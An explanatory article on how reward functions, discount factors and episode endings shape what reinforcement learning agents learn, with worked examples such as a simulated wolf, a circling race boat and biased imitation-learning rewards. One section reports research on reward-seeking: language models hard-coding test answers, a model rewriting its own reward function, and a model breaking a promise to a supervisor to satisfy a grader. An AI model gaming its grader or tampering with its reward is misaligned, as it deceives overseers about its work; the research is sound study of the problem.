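# How reward design and episode truncation determine what a reinforcement learning agent learns to optimise

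## What a reinforcement learning agent is asked to maximise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board and video games, robots that walk, and more recently language models that solve mathematical problems and write software.

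A reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole run, rather than any single reward. The designer decides how much reward each step gives, when the run ends, and how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Changing any of these can change which behaviour produces the highest total.

### States, actions and returns

The usual formal account is in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which is the situation it is in, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a number, the per-step reward. In a chess program, the state is the position on the board and the action is a move; the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else. The agent picks its actions using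 a rule called its policy, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it.

The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return. If the episode lasts T steps, and $r_t$ stands for the reward at step t, the simplest return is

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Chance usually plays some part in what happens, so training aims at the average return over many episodes.

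This sum breaks down when a task has no natural end. An agent that gets 1 point a step for ever has an infinite return, and so does an agent that gets 2 points a step, so the sum cannot rank one above the other. The standard remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count more. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted total is finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

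The same fraction, 1/(1−γ), serves as a rough horizon, the number of future steps that matter. If rewards are not discounted but the episode has a 1−γ chance of ending after every step, the agent reaches the second reward with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. Its expected total reward is then exactly the discounted sum, and the episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats discounting as a finite-horizon setting for this reason. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, however. At γ = 0.9, those after the tenth step carry about 35% of the total weight. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) also points out that a constant γ may be a poor model of random endings when the agent's actions affect the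 chance of an ending.

Most learning algorithms learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return still to come from a given state, so that they can update before the full return is known. This estimate matters when an episode is cut short.

### Two ways for an episode to stop

Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination is part of the task, as when a walking robot falls over and can earn no further reward. Truncation is imposed from outside the task, for example when the designer's software stops the run at a time limit while the robot is still on its feet. The robot could have earned more reward if the run had continued, so a learning algorithm should use its value estimate in place of that missing reward.

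When a game's rules fix its length, running out of time is part of the task and counts as termination rather than truncation. The agent then needs to observe how much time remains, because the best move with one step left may differ from the best move with fifty.

### Goal or stay

A small example shows how much the ending rule and the discount factor alone can affect which choice is best for an agent. At the start of an episode, the agent chooses between two options and cannot switch later. It can walk to a goal, which it reaches on its third step, collecting 10 points and ending the episode. Or it can stay where it is and collect 1 point per step for as long as the episode lasts.

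| Limit on steps | γ | Return from the goal | Return from staying | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (no discounting) | 10 | 5 | Goal |
| 20 | 1 (no discounting) | 10 | 20 | Stay |
| None | 0.8 | 6.4 | 5 | Goal |
| None | 0.9 | 8.1 | 10 | Stay |

The 10 points arrive on the third step, so γ multiplies them twice. They are worth 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 when γ is 0.8, and 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 when γ is 0.9. Staying for ever is worth 1/(1−γ). The best behaviour differs between rows even though the rewards are the same.

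Without discounting, the two courses tie at a limit of 10 steps. Without a limit, they tie at a γ of about 0.87. Discounting makes later points worth less, so at γ = 0.9 the limit has to reach 16 steps before staying earns the higher return.

Staying is best at very short and long horizons, and going to the goal is best only in between. At γ = 0.3 the goal is worth 0.9 and staying is worth about 1.4. Staying also wins under a limit of two steps, because the agent cannot reach the goal in that time. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the best choice also switches twice. One branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The other gives 0, then 50, then −50, and is worth more than 10 only when γ lies between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A designer who finds the same best behaviour at a low γ and a high γ therefore cannot be sure that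 it is also best at the values in between.

Discounting can change the ranking of policies even when the only reward is for success. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers an agent that receives 1 at the end of an episode if it has succeeded and 0 otherwise. If all episodes have the same length, discounting shrinks every success equally and the ranking doesn't change. If episodes can end early, a success at step T is worth $\gamma^T$, so earlier successes are worth more. With γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds at step 10 in 80% of episodes has an average return of about 0.72, which beats the 0.54 or so for a policy that succeeds at step 50 in 90% of episodes. A designer who cares only about the success rate can avoid this by setting γ to 1, which is safe here because every episode ends.

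### Goal, objective and behaviour

The reward function, the ending rules and the discount factor γ together make up the specified objective, which can differ from the designer's goal. Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that gets 1 point for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and does not get better at escaping. Under this objective, a slow escape is worth as much as a quick one. A γ below 1 would make quicker escapes worth more, and so would a reward offset, here a small penalty on every step. Sutton and Barto also give a chess example, in which a program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them even when doing so loses the game.

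The behaviour that training produces can differ from both the goal and the objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The reward was correct, but running right and seeking the coin earned the same return on every training level, so only a level with the coin somewhere else could distinguish them.

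### Does the agent want the reward?

The coin case bears on a longer argument about what a trained agent pursues. Textbooks commonly describe an agent as seeking to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed that description in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO and REINFORCE. These algorithms use reward after the agent has acted, to set the direction and size of a change to the network. The change makes the actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations.

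Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but Turner argues that it still has no motive to press the button, because training never strengthened any computation aimed at pressing it.

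Turner thinks that agents don't have to pursue reward just because training selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, humans would aim to pass on their genes because evolution selected for that, and for the most part they don't. Training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training levels, training favours agents that head for red objects. Some algorithms are guaranteed by theorems to converge on the policy with the highest return, but Turner replies that the theorems require more thorough exploration than any agent in the real world could survive.

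Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that a policy that understands its situation and picks the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore a policy that only tries to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. How strongly it does so depends largely on how often earning reward differs from completing the task in training. Steve Byrnes argued in the same thread that if the two differ only in some unusual case, such as the agent seizing the button, an agent that already cares about the task might avoid that case and never learn from it. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible when small differences are always present. An agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like. Christiano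 and Finnveden's position seems stronger for language models, whose graders are imperfect in many small ways.

The writer Gwern raised a different objection in an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. In his example, a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left if the levers are then swapped, much as Turner would predict. But the same algorithm can also train a network with a memory, on levers that swap from time to time, with the history of its rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes over, with no further training. An algorithm that contains no plan for getting reward has produced a policy that tracks reward, so we can't in general infer what a policy does from the algorithm that trained it.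 The example does not quite meet Turner's own test for a "reward optimizer", which is an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, because getting the reward is the task here.

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by hard-coding the expected test answers, and many readers took this as a refutation of Turner's argument. Turner disagreed in a follow-up on his website, TurnTrout. He called finding an unintended way to produce high-scoring work specification gaming, and wrote that an agent can do it without pursuing reward itself. He pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, by gradual steps, into rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent early in training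 has no concept of reward, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about it. However, language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not bring it about spontaneously.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested part of this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 training, taken before any safety training, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time and the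 other copy 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes will score well, as it apparently did in this run. This is a weaker claim than the one Turner denied, because the method does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, and no model had to choose between getting reward and finishing the task. The result still counts against treating Turner's essay as a reason to stop worrying about the grader.

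### What "learns to optimise" can mean

A high return does not show what motivates an agent. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris argue that an agent that wants reward, an agent that complies with training to keep its influence for some other purpose, and an agent with a mix of useful habits can all score equally well in training. They add that when the reward is flawed, the motivation the designer intended is generally not among the best-scoring ones.

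Saying that an agent "learns to optimise" something need not imply that the agent wants anything. It can mean that a policy has the highest average return of all possible policies under the specified objective. For the goal-or-stay agent, we can work this out on paper, without training. It can also mean that a particular algorithm, with a given network and amount of experience, arrived at a certain behaviour. To establish that, we have to run the training and observe the result.

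Even in a simple environment, the objective that matches the evaluation measure can differ from the one that trains the best agent. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to gather 40 items from two clusters on a grid and judged them by the reward they collected, in total and per step. The undiscounted return (γ = 1) matches the total, but agents trained with it did not do best. The best results came with γ = 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps, when the items were close together, and with γ = 0.969, about 32 steps, when they were more spread out.

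## Time penalties, survival rewards and the simulated wolf that ended its own episode

In a wolf-and-sheep game that many people shared on the Chinese web in 2021, a reinforcement learning agent played the wolf and had to catch sheep. After some training, it began running into a boulder, which killed it and ended the episode. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, the wolf got 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a boulder, and lost 0.1 for every second without a catch.

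Over 20,000 training iterations, the designers saw the wolf get worse and worse at catching sheep. It had learned to crash into the boulder because that lost fewer points than chasing a sheep and failing to catch it. On the social network Weibo, people saw their own burnout in the wolf. One commenter compared the wolves to temporary workers, the sheep to promotions that never come, and the boulder to *tangping* ("lying flat"), slang for refusing to overwork.

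Others blamed the scoring, but Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. When the team trained the network for longer, the wolf improved and eventually learned to catch the sheep.

### When crashing pays

We can check Sdust's explanation against the game's actual points, but we have to assume the times. Suppose an episode lasts at most 20 seconds, a successful chase takes 10 seconds, and the wolf can reach a boulder in 1 second.

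| Outcome | Length | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Catches a sheep | 10 seconds | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Chases and fails | 20 seconds | −2 |
| Hits a boulder | 1 second | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 |

If a fraction p of chases succeed, chasing earns 9p − 2(1 − p) = 11p − 2 points on average. This is more than the −1.1 points for crashing when p is above 0.9/11, or about 8%. A wolf that succeeds in 5% of its chases averages −1.45 points and does better to crash, while one that succeeds in 20% averages 0.2 and does better to hunt.

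Crashing into a boulder therefore suits a wolf that hunts poorly, but it is not the best policy under this reward. A wolf that always catches its sheep earns 9 points, which is more than any crash can earn. On these numbers, Sdust was right that the wolf needed more practice.

The 8% depends heavily on the assumed time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, a failed chase loses 6 points, and the wolf has to succeed in about 33% of its chases for hunting to score better than crashing. With a two-minute limit, it has to succeed in about 52%. With a limit below 11 seconds, crashing is never the better choice. Discounting works like a shorter limit. If γ is 0.9 per second, a failed 20-second chase loses only about 0.88 discounted points, which is less than the wolf would lose by crashing, so even a wolf with no chance of a catch should keep running.

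A wolf below the threshold can also get stuck there, because crashing after one second gives it hardly any practice at hunting. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps such a trap for a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. When the pendulum received only negative rewards and the episode ended once it strayed too far, ending early was a local optimum, meaning a behaviour that no small change improves. Researchers like to end failed episodes early because it usually makes training much faster, but according to the paper, earlier work gave too little warning about combining this with negative rewards.

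It suggests applying a penalty on the last step of a failed episode, or giving a bonus for every step survived. For the wolf, raising the crash penalty from 1 point to anything above 1.9 would make crashing worse than the longest failed chase, assuming the 20-second limit. With a 60-second limit, the penalty would have to exceed 5.9 points, so a designer who lengthens the episode also has to raise the penalty.

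### An offset counts once for every step

The wolf's time penalty is a reward offset, a constant c added to the reward of every step. If an episode lasts T steps and its return without the offset is G, the undiscounted return with the offset is

$$G' = (r_1 + c) + (r_2 + c) + \dots + (r_T + c) = G + cT$$

The same holds for averages: a policy's average return changes by c times the average length of its episodes.

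If every episode has the same length, adding a constant offset to the reward at each step changes every policy's total by the same amount. A penalty of 0.1 over 20 steps, for example, takes 2 points from each policy. The offset might make learning easier or harder, but it can't change how the policies rank. If the agent has some control over episode length, however, a negative offset favours policies with short episodes and a positive one favours policies with long episodes. When two policies differ in average episode length, a large enough offset of the right sign will overturn any lead that one has over the other on the remaining rewards.

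Without the time penalty, chasing always beats crashing, since a failed chase loses no points and a crash loses 1. The penalty needed to reverse this depends on the wolf's skill. Under the same assumed times, crashing becomes the better choice above about 0.05 a second for a wolf that never catches anything, 0.43 for one that succeeds half the time, and 1.22 for one that always succeeds in 10 seconds. At 0.1 a second, more training can stop the crashing, but at 1.3 it couldn't unless the wolf also learned to catch sheep faster, because even a wolf that always succeeds in 10 seconds would score higher by crashing.

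With discounting, the offset adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. This still grows with the length of the episode, but it levels off at $c/(1-\gamma)$.

Designers usually add a time penalty to make quick catches score higher than slow ones, but the same penalty also makes a quick death score higher than a slow hunt. Any agent with an easy way to end the episode early faces this choice, including language-model agents that can stop working on a task.

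### Paying the agent to stay

Turning the penalty into a bonus can make the wolf prolong the episode instead of ending it early. Suppose the wolf earns 0.1 points a second instead of losing them. Catching the sheep at 10 seconds is then worth 11 points and idling until the limit is worth 2, but following the sheep and catching it in the last second is worth 12. Waiting gives a higher expected score whenever the risk of losing the sheep in the meantime is below 10%. If the bonus is above 1 point a second, never catching the sheep beats catching it at 10 seconds. Without a time limit or discounting, any bonus makes waiting forever the better choice.

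Survival bonuses are nonetheless common in training robots to walk, where staying upright is part of the task. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker. The agent had trouble learning to walk without a bonus, and exploited the bonus when it was too large.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes one-time bonuses from repeated ones. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, although it can still change which trajectory scores best. A bonus given at every step can encourage the agent to prolong the episode, much as a boat in a game, described in the next section, circled to collect points.

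Potential-based shaping adds reward at every step without changing the best policy, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent loses on leaving a state what it gained by entering it, so the extra rewards cancel along the trajectory.

A constant offset can take this form too, but only if the last step of the episode adds c/(1−γ) instead of c, which is the discounted total of receiving c for ever. With γ at 0.99 and c at −0.1, the last second would subtract 10 points, and every episode would lose exactly 10 points in discounted terms, whether it lasted one second or a hundred. The wolf would then have no reason to hurry towards a boulder or a sheep, so this change is useful only when the designer didn't want the offset.

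### Learned rewards with a built-in sign

A reward can also contain an offset that nobody chose. In imitation learning, the agent gets recordings of an expert but no reward from the task itself. A widely used method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), derives a reward from the recordings by training a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. For a state s and an action a, the discriminator outputs D(s, a), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the pair came from the expert. The agent gets a higher reward for actions with a higher D, so it learns to behave in ways that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

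Researchers have commonly used two formulas to turn D into a reward, −log(1−D) and log D. With natural logarithms, they give these values:

| D | −log(1−D) | log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 |

Both formulas rise with D, but their signs matter because the agent gets 0 after the episode ends. The reward −log(1−D) is never negative, so 0 is the worst possible reward and the agent has a reason to keep the episode going however badly it imitates, which is survival bias. The reward log D is never positive, so 0 is the best possible reward and the agent has a reason to end the episode, which is termination bias. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced a set of related failures to this zero reward.

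Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The step back earns almost no reward because the expert never takes it, but it lets the agent collect the reward for going from 1 to 2 a second time. With γ at 0.99 and the values that an ideal discriminator would assign, the detour earns about 2.4 and the expert's path about 1.8. For the expert's path to earn more, the reward for going from 1 to 2 would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for the step to the goal.

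Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, give a more general version of the argument. They imagine a perfect discriminator that pays R for the expert's action and 0 for anything else, and an expert who finishes in p steps. An agent copies the expert for p − 1 steps and then, one step short of the end, starts to alternate between a wrong action and a right one. It gives up the final payment of R, and in exchange it collects R on every second step for ever. Measured from the step where the two part ways, finishing is worth R and looping is worth

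$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R$$

Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ is at least about 0.618. In practice γ is usually close to 1, and at 0.99 the loop is worth almost 50 times as much as the last step it replaces. The proof assumes that the episode has no time limit and that the agent can undo its wrong actions. It doesn't require the discriminator to make mistakes, so an agent can fail to imitate the expert because it maximises this reward well.

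Jena and colleagues then trained agents on five small gridworlds, using 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Episodes in these two grids end only when the agent succeeds or time runs out. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by failing. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the agent has opened the red one first. In DistShift, the agent can fail by stepping into lava.

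| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |

The agents with the positive reward almost never completed the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit, as the looping argument predicts. The agents with the negative reward had no trouble on grids where only success could end an episode before the time limit. They did somewhat worse where failure could also end it, and on GoToDoor their episodes were also shorter than those of a more successful method. Jena and colleagues write that the negative reward fails on these grids, which seems too strong given success rates of 83% to 93%, from three training runs each. Termination bias reduced these agents' success rates far less than survival bias reduced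 those of the agents with the positive reward.

The last row of the table shows the effect of the reward's sign alone. With D fixed at 0.5, every step gives a reward of −0.69 whatever the agent does, so the reward contains no information about the expert. The agent still solved Empty every time, because ending the episode quickly there means reaching the goal. On GoToDoor it headed for the nearest door, which is the red one about a quarter of the time.

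Kostrikov and colleagues found the same effect with positive rewards. They fixed D at 0.5 in the positive formula and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent got 0.69 for each step it stayed up. Without seeing any demonstrations, it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. This was better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly from the recordings. But when a robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, an agent trained with the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 expert recordings.

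### Telling bias from skill

A good score on Hopper can therefore mean that an algorithm has learned from the expert, or only that its reward happens to be positive. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two tasks to distinguish these cases. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should stay. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should leave as soon as it can. The learning algorithm receives only demonstrations by an expert who makes the right choice in each task.

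An algorithm can get a perfect score on EarlyTerm+ by always prolonging the episode, or on EarlyTerm− by always ending it early, without having learned anything. Only an algorithm that uses the demonstrations can pass both.

Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL, each with 15 random seeds. The versions in the software libraries Stable Baselines and imitation matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A version by the researcher Justin Fu did the reverse. These differences came from the sign of a formula in the code, but someone who tested only one implementation on one task could have concluded that GAIL solves the task perfectly or that GAIL is useless.

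They also tested an algorithm that learns a reward from a judge's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. On the EarlyTerm tasks, its results ranged from expert level to no better than random, depending on the seed. The clips all had the same length and every step had the same true reward, so no clip was better than another and the algorithm learned nothing. The agent kept the reward that its network had started with, so whether it stayed or left depended on chance.

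The offset rule applies here too. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparisons between such clips cannot determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that when episodes can vary in length, this arbitrary constant may determine whether the agent tries to end them. It suggests that this may partly explain why researchers in this area so often force every task to have a fixed length.

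### Giving a value to what comes after the end

Fixing the episode length isn't always possible, and it rules out ending a failed episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues instead dropped the assumption that the time after an episode is worth zero. In their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an episode that terminates leads into an absorbing state, an extra state that the agent never leaves. An additional input to the network marks this state. The discriminator trains on it in both the expert's recordings and the agent's own runs, and learns a reward for it as for any other state.

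If the expert reaches its goal quickly and the agent loops, the absorbing state appears more often in the expert's data, so the discriminator gives it a high reward, which encourages the agent to finish. If the expert stays upright and the agent keeps falling, the state appears more often in the agent's data and gets a low reward. The designer therefore does not have to know beforehand whether the task is about surviving or finishing. DAC adds the absorbing state only after real terminations, so it does not treat a recording cut short by a time limit as one in which the expert chose to stop. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to reach the blocks from noisy recordings of people steering it in virtual reality.

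*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences* applies a similar fix to the comparison-based method by adding endless steps after termination and setting their reward to 0. Clips that run past the end then contain steps whose reward cannot change, so a constant added to the other steps no longer cancels out. In its experiments, this moved the highest learned values closer to 0, where they should be, for every amount of training data tried.

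Jena and colleagues raise several objections to DAC. It requires modifying the environment, which isn't always possible. The agent also has one more reward to learn, and in their tests it learned more slowly. The most serious objection is that all endings lead to the same absorbing state. When an agent opens the wrong door in GoToDoor, the discriminator can penalise that step, but from then on the agent collects the same reward as an expert who opened the right one. At γ = 0.99, the steps after the ending together carry 99 times the weight of the step that caused it, so their rewards can easily outweigh the penalty.

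Their version of DAC succeeded in 26% of episodes on GoToDoor, about what an agent would get by opening doors at random, 70% on RedBlueDoors and 76% on DistShift. The plain negative reward did better on all three. They rebuilt DAC around a different learning algorithm, one that learns only from fresh experience, so these results don't quite test the original method. But the objection about shared endings doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm.

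### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues propose the simpler repair of adding the two formulas together. The result, log D − log(1−D), is 0 when D is 0.5, about 2.2 when D is 0.9 and about −2.2 when D is 0.1. They call it a neutral reward. Another imitation method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), already used it.

With a perfect discriminator, the agent now gets R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent that loops one step short of the goal gets −R for each wrong action before it can earn R for the next right one. Because the penalty comes first and later rewards are discounted, the loop's total return is negative. Finishing earns R, so it is better for every γ. An agent that copies the expert up to the last step and then takes a wrong exit gets −R where the expert gets R, so it also does worse than the expert. In the gridworlds, the neutral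 reward did at least as well as every alternative, scoring 100% on Empty and DoorKey, 97% on GoToDoor and DistShift, and 91% on RedBlueDoors.

The argument against early exits assumes, though, that the agent can already copy the expert almost to the end, which an agent at the start of training can't do. If it picks the expert's action with probability q at each step, it earns (2q − 1)R per step on average, which is negative whenever q is below one half. Such an agent does best by ending the episode as soon as possible, for the same reason that a wolf with a success rate below 8% does best by hitting the boulder. Kostrikov and colleagues had already seen this in AIRL. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

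Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested the neutral reward and seven others on six standard control tasks. The neutral reward did much worse on these tasks than in the gridworlds. The scores below are for agents trained with the PPO algorithm on five expert recordings. A score near 1 means the agent performed about as well as the expert.

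| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| log D − log(1−D) | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| D | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| $e^D$ | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.70 |

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought, since the positive reward worked on all six tasks. The offset rule suggests instead that these tasks could hardly have exposed the bias. Episodes in HalfCheetah and Reacher always run to a fixed length, and the choice of formula made almost no difference there. In the other four tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, so a bias towards survival also pushes the agent towards doing the task. None of the six tasks rewards an agent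 for finishing quickly, except perhaps BipedalWalker, where the course has an end.

The last two rows of the table come close to a direct test of the rule. The reward $e^D$ is roughly D plus a bonus of 1 at every step. The bonus changed nothing on the two fixed-length tasks, but the score fell from 1.08 to 0.24 on Walker2d and from expert level to zero on Ant. Wang and Li guess that giving a reward of at least 1 for any action, however unlike the expert's, spoils early training. This fits what Reda and colleagues found with large survival bonuses, and it means that a positive offset can be too big even in a task about staying upright.

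The neutral reward's failures also depended on the learning algorithm. When Wang and Li replaced PPO with TD3, agents with the neutral reward imitated the expert on BipedalWalker very well. Agents with log D failed there under every algorithm they tried.

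## The racing boat that collected points and never finished

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

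The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to keep turning in a large circle, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

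More training helped the wolf in the previous section because catching sheep was the best policy under its reward. The boat would not have learned to finish the race with more training, because circling earned more reward than finishing.

### How long the race has to last

Circling can outscore finishing only if the targets reappear and the episode lasts long enough. Finishing presumably ends the race, so a boat that crosses the line stops scoring. OpenAI's post gives neither the point values nor the episode length, so the numbers in this example are invented.

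Suppose each target is worth 100 points. One boat races the whole course, hits 30 targets and finishes after 100 seconds with 3,000 points. Another follows the course for 20 seconds, hits 6 targets, turns into the lagoon, and from then on hits 3 targets every 15 seconds.

| Length of episode | Points from finishing | Points from circling |
|---|---|---|
| 110 seconds | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 140 seconds | 3,000 | 3,000 |
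| 170 seconds | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| 320 seconds | 3,000 | 6,600 |

The circling boat enters the lagoon at 20 seconds with 600 points and then earns 20 points a second. The two boats tie when 600 + 20(T − 20) = 3,000, so T = 140 seconds. Circling scores more in any appreciably longer episode, and its lead is 20% at 170 seconds.

Circling earns more points in total here, even though it earns them more slowly, because a boat that races makes 30 points a second for only 100 seconds. If it could start another lap straight after finishing, racing would earn more than circling at every episode length.

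A bonus for finishing only raises the threshold. With these numbers, a bonus of 1,000 points raises it from 140 to 190 seconds, and without a time limit or discounting, no bonus is large enough to make finishing the better choice. Discounting can do so, but only if γ is below about 0.986 per second, a horizon of roughly 73 seconds. A simpler fix is to award points for each target only once per episode. The circling boat could then earn no more than 900 points, and a small finishing bonus would reward the racing boat for crossing the line after its last target.

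### Paying for approach and charging for retreat

Rewards for getting closer to a goal can also produce circling. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards its destination. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the agent learned to circle the destination at varying distances and collect reward indefinitely. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, attributes such early failures to the lack of a penalty for leaving. If an agent is rewarded each time it enters an area and loses nothing when it leaves, it can gain more reward by leaving and coming back.

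Potential-based shaping, introduced in the previous section, adds the missing penalty. The score Φ, called the potential, could be how far along the course the boat is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose an agent loops through three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 2, 5 and 3. Without discounting, it gains 3 points going from A to B, loses 2 from B to C and loses 1 from C back to A, so a full lap adds nothing to its score. If the bonus rewarded each rise in potential but ignored each fall, the agent would gain 3 points a lap for as long as it kept going.

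The cancelling also works with discounting. In the discounted sum of F over T steps, each state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, with the same power of γ, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

With γ at 0.9, the three steps of the loop earn 2.5, −2.3 and −1.2. Their discounted sum is 2.5 − 2.07 − 0.97, or about −0.54, which matches the formula, (0.9³ − 1) × 2. If the agent never stops, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

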